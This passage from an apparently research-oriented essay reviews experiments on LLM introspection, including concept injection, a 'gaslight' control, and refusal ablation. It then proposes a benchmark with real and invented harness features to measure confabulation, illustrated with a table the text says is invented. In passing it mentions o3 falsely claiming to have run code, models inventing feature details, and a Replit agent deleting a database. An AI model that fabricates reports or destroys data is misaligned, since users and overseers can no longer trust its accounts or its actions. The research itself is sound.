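Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown the fourth condition directly. The evidence for it is that a model must do more than repeat a concept to say whether it has noticed something unexpected. Lindsey also warns that details in a successful reply may be made up. Opus 4.1 correctly reported one injected thought and called it "overly intense", but the experiment gives no reason to believe that description.

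### Testing for a simpler explanation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a convincing test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that nobody could solve it from the prompt alone. It must also show second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations.

The first condition isn't enough, because a simple program could meet it by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The program would detect many injections, and no observer could match it by reading the prompt. But it would only measure the size of the activations, without representing a thought as a thought.

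#### Tests that a model can solve from the prompt

Singh and colleagues first re-examined two studies in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. In one, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, the model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried." The researchers sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model examples from each group and asked it which group new sentences belonged to. It did much better than chance, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations.

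But the groups also reflected what the sentences meant. When Singh and colleagues used random labels to create a grouping unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group. For groups based on the pattern that explained the most variation in the activations, a simple classifier given only the words' initial representations did at least as well as the model.

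The other study, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The models then predicted, in three categories, how strongly their activations favored each answer, and were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the pairs of names from the prompts, such as "France" and "Rome", and the best ones were right 50% to 57% of the time. The models could therefore have based their predictions on properties of the names, such as how common they are.

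#### Injections and misleading prompts

Lindsey's experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the prompt contains no clue about the injection. Singh and colleagues instead question what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, every injection made the model's state unusual and nothing else did, so a model that detected only that something was odd would have given the same answers as one that detected a change to its activations.

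To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was "obsessed" with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This makes the input strange without directly altering the model's activations.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had only two possible answers, an injected thought or nothing. They detected many real injections and very rarely reported one falsely on ordinary trials. But they often reported an injection when only the prompt was unusual.

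The researchers then gave the models "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also came close to Lindsey's result with two possible answers but failed with three. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, so not all large models have this ability.

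### Replies from both sides

Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the versions of Claude that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't edit those models' activations. Claude might be able to distinguish the two kinds of trial that Llama could not. In one of Lindsey's experiments, models could both name a concept injected while they read a sentence and copy the sentence accurately, so they had kept the concept separate from the text. But Lindsey didn't ask them to identify the cause of an oddity, which is the task the open models failed.

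Singh and colleagues also concede that a model that fails to identify the source of a change may still be able to monitor itself. A person can notice that they are anxious without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it. They conclude that Lindsey's result is insufficient evidence for introspection, not that models lack it.

The disagreement is partly over what counts as awareness. Lindsey accepts that a model may register only that a thought was unusual in its context, and counts this as a limited form of awareness. Singh and colleagues reply that a general reaction to irregularity can produce the same answer without any representation of a thought. Injecting "ocean" also makes the model more likely to write "ocean", so its ability to name the concept doesn't settle the question. The general reaction and this higher likelihood could together produce the answer "yes, and it's about the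 ocean."

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who also worked on the temperature study, found support for this in open models. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald report that models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't identify the injected concept.

Defenders of introspection argue that ordinary tests miss much of the ability because training teaches models to deny having inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues including Lindsey, reports that removing the internal patterns behind refusals raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gap grew from about 11 to 56 percentage points, so a greater tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the increase in detection.

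Information in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that almost always denied injections into earlier parts of its context. A more informative prompt raised detection from 0.3% to nearly 40% and false reports by only 0.6 percentage points.

These results weaken the argument that models lack introspection because they usually fail the test, since a failure may reflect a learned habit of denial. But they don't answer Singh and colleagues' objection, because a model that detects only general oddities would also report more of them once nothing suppressed its reports. Only a test that includes other oddities, such as the gaslight prompt, can show whether the model detects changed activations specifically.

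Training can also create the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which light additional training raised detection to as high as 95.5%, with no false reports. The model identified 71.2% of concepts it hadn't seen in training. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that models have more of the ability than they normally show. But the training may instead have built a mechanism for this one task, so Singh and colleagues left such models out of their tests.

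In later work at Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a broader mechanism. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they used a technique that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. They report that a small set of internal representations is available for reports and flexible reasoning, while much more processing happens automatically. If so, a model's reports could depend on its inner states in ordinary use, without an injection. Most of its processing would also be unavailable to it, so its explanation of how it reached an answer could leave out steps that mattered.

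The most recent review, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), is less favorable. Shiller repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally undermines the case for it.

Shiller adds that outsiders can't examine the most promising models. Shiller thinks that because open models produce similar results for other reasons, researchers inside the companies now have to show that their own models are different. Anthropic could do this by running the three-answer test on current Claude models.

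This debate has little bearing on most things that models say about themselves. Even if Lindsey is right, Opus 4.1 noticed an artificial change only about one time in five, when it knew what to look for. That is weak evidence that a model is right when it says it misread an instruction because it was trying to be helpful. Opus 4.1 also didn't need to know that Claude Code has hooks to detect these changes.

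### What does carry over

Errors about tools show that a model can write a fluent answer when it has no evidence, a habit that can also affect its other self-reports. A model does this when it invents the settings for a feature, as o3 did when it claimed to have run code on a laptop. The unverified details in Lindsey's successful trials may have the same origin. A model can accurately report an injection and then invent a description of how it felt, just as it can correctly say that hooks exist and then invent their format.

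Models also rely on what others have written when they describe themselves. Variengien suggests that text about earlier models shapes a new model's view of itself, and the same text includes many descriptions of inner lives, both human and artificial. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, warns that models can draw convincing introspective answers from memorized text, and therefore argues for methods that don't take a model's statements at face value.

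A model's denials need as much caution as its claims. Opus 5 says it doesn't know its message limits because Anthropic tells it to say so. Similarly, a model trained to say that it has no feelings will say so whether or not it has any. The denial may still be true, but it isn't evidence about whether the model has feelings.

Finally, a model's confidence may not reflect where its answer came from. A model can sound as certain describing a menu from memory as describing one it has just read. This matters for reports about inner states because users often take "I'm sure" as a measurement of something inside the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) examines whether models have inside information about their own correctness. It cites earlier work in which predictors trained on many models' past answers did about as well as predictors built for a single model. If that holds generally, a model's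 estimate that it is right adds little to what an observer could work out from the question.

So a weaker form of the first inference holds. If a model invents a feature without expressing doubt, we have reason to give less weight to its other unsupported statements, including those about itself. An outdated answer is a weaker reason to do so, particularly if the model said that its information might be old.

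### A test with an answer key

Questions about a model's harness are a good way to measure these habits because researchers can check the answers. If Claude Code says that version 2.1.233 has a certain command, a researcher can install that version and try it. Nobody has a similar way to check reports about what Claude feels or why the Replit agent deleted a database.

The questions would come from a dated changelog. Some would be about features that existed before the model's training cutoff and haven't changed, some about features the developer added or removed after the cutoff, and some about plausible features that never existed. All would take the same form, such as "Can a user of this version do X with command Y?" The model could answer yes, answer no or decline.

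Without the invented features, a model could score well on new features by agreeing that everything exists. A model that relies on its weights can't tell a feature added after its cutoff from an invented one, since it has read about neither. The honest response to both is to say it doesn't know.

Each model would answer under four conditions:

- **Weights only:** there is no system prompt, and the model has no tools.
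- **System prompt:** the model gets the harness's usual instructions but can't open any files or pages.
- **Documentation:** it can also search the manual for the installed version.
- **Source code:** it can search the installed version's code instead of the manual.

OpenClaw would suit this test better than Claude Code because its source code is public and it runs models from several companies, so researchers could give those models the same questions and files. If Claude and GPT answer equally well from the code, their success comes from reading it, as expected from the argument about public facts.

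Researchers would count correct answers, whether yes or no, and how often the model declined to answer. They would split wrong answers into false claims, which waste a user's time, and false denials, which stop a user from trying a feature that would work.

### The test in numbers

Suppose the researchers ask 100 questions about changes after the cutoff, 70 about features the developer added and 30 about features it removed. The results in this example are invented.

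| Condition | Correct | False denials | False claims | Declined | Correct out of all 100 | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 20 | 38 | 12 | 30 | 20% | 29% |
| System prompt | 30 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 30% | 46% |
| Documentation | 85 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 85% | 89% |
| Source code | 88 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 88% | 91% |

Using only its weights, the model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 50 wrong and declines 30, so it is right on 29% of the 70 it answers. With documentation, it gets 85 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 5, so it is right on 89% of the 95 it answers.

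Both percentages are needed. A model that correctly answered only five easy questions and declined the rest would score 100% on the ones it answered but 5% overall, and would be of little use. A model that never declined to answer could have a respectable overall score and still mislead users often.

The 29% is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. This doesn't imply low ability, because every question in this group concerns something that changed. A model that remembered the old product perfectly and answered every question would get them all wrong. The questions about unchanged features show whether the model's memory is otherwise good.

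Asking about invented features tests whether the model can tell real features from plausible invented ones. Suppose that with weights only, it answers yes to 14 of the 70 added features and 10 of 50 invented ones. Both rates are 20%, so its yes answers don't indicate which features exist. With documentation, it answers yes to 62 of the 70 and 2 of the 50, or 89% and 4%. The difference of 85 percentage points measures how well it separates real features from invented ones. Lindsey scored models similarly, by subtracting the rate of false reports from the rate of correctly identified injections.

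With 100 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so documentation and source code could easily change places in the table with another sample. But the gap between 20% and 85% is far too large to be due to chance. In this example, source code also leads to more false claims than documentation does, which might happen if the model found code for an unfinished feature and assumed users could turn it on.

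#### Asking where the answer came from

After each answer, researchers could also ask the model whether the answer came from memory, the system prompt, the documentation or the code. The log records which pages the model opened, so they can check this self-report too.

Suppose the model credits the documentation for all 95 answers it gave in that condition, but the log records it opening a relevant page for only 80 of them. Then 15 of its reports, or 16%, are unsupported, even if most of those answers are correct. A high rate would be a reason to doubt the sources the model gives for other statements. A low rate wouldn't prove introspection, because the model could read the log in its context, as an observer could.

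#### Keeping the test fair

Invented features could be easy to spot from their wording. Researchers can check for this using Singh and colleagues' method, which trains a simple classifier on the questions alone. If the classifier can separate real features from invented ones, the researchers need to rewrite the questions.

Researchers can't rely on the changelog alone, because release notes contain errors and features roll out gradually. They should try each feature in the tested installation before adding it to the answer key. They should also recheck the invented features whenever they repeat the test, because a developer may have built one since.

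The cutoff may be uncertain, as Shankar's quizzes suggest for Opus 5. Researchers should separately group questions about the months between the official and estimated dates, so that they don't mistake an error about the cutoff for an error about the product. Once the questions are public, later models may also learn the answers in training, so the researchers will need new questions based on later releases.

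Several published tests cover parts of this design. Qian and colleagues sorted questions by date, but their facts came from economics and finance. Yin and colleagues asked models for tools they didn't have, and Cheng and colleagues asked them to do tasks that had become impossible. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests models' knowledge of what kind of system they are. None of the four includes questions about both real and invented harness features from before and after the cutoff, and none compares answers based on weights, system prompt, documentation and source code.
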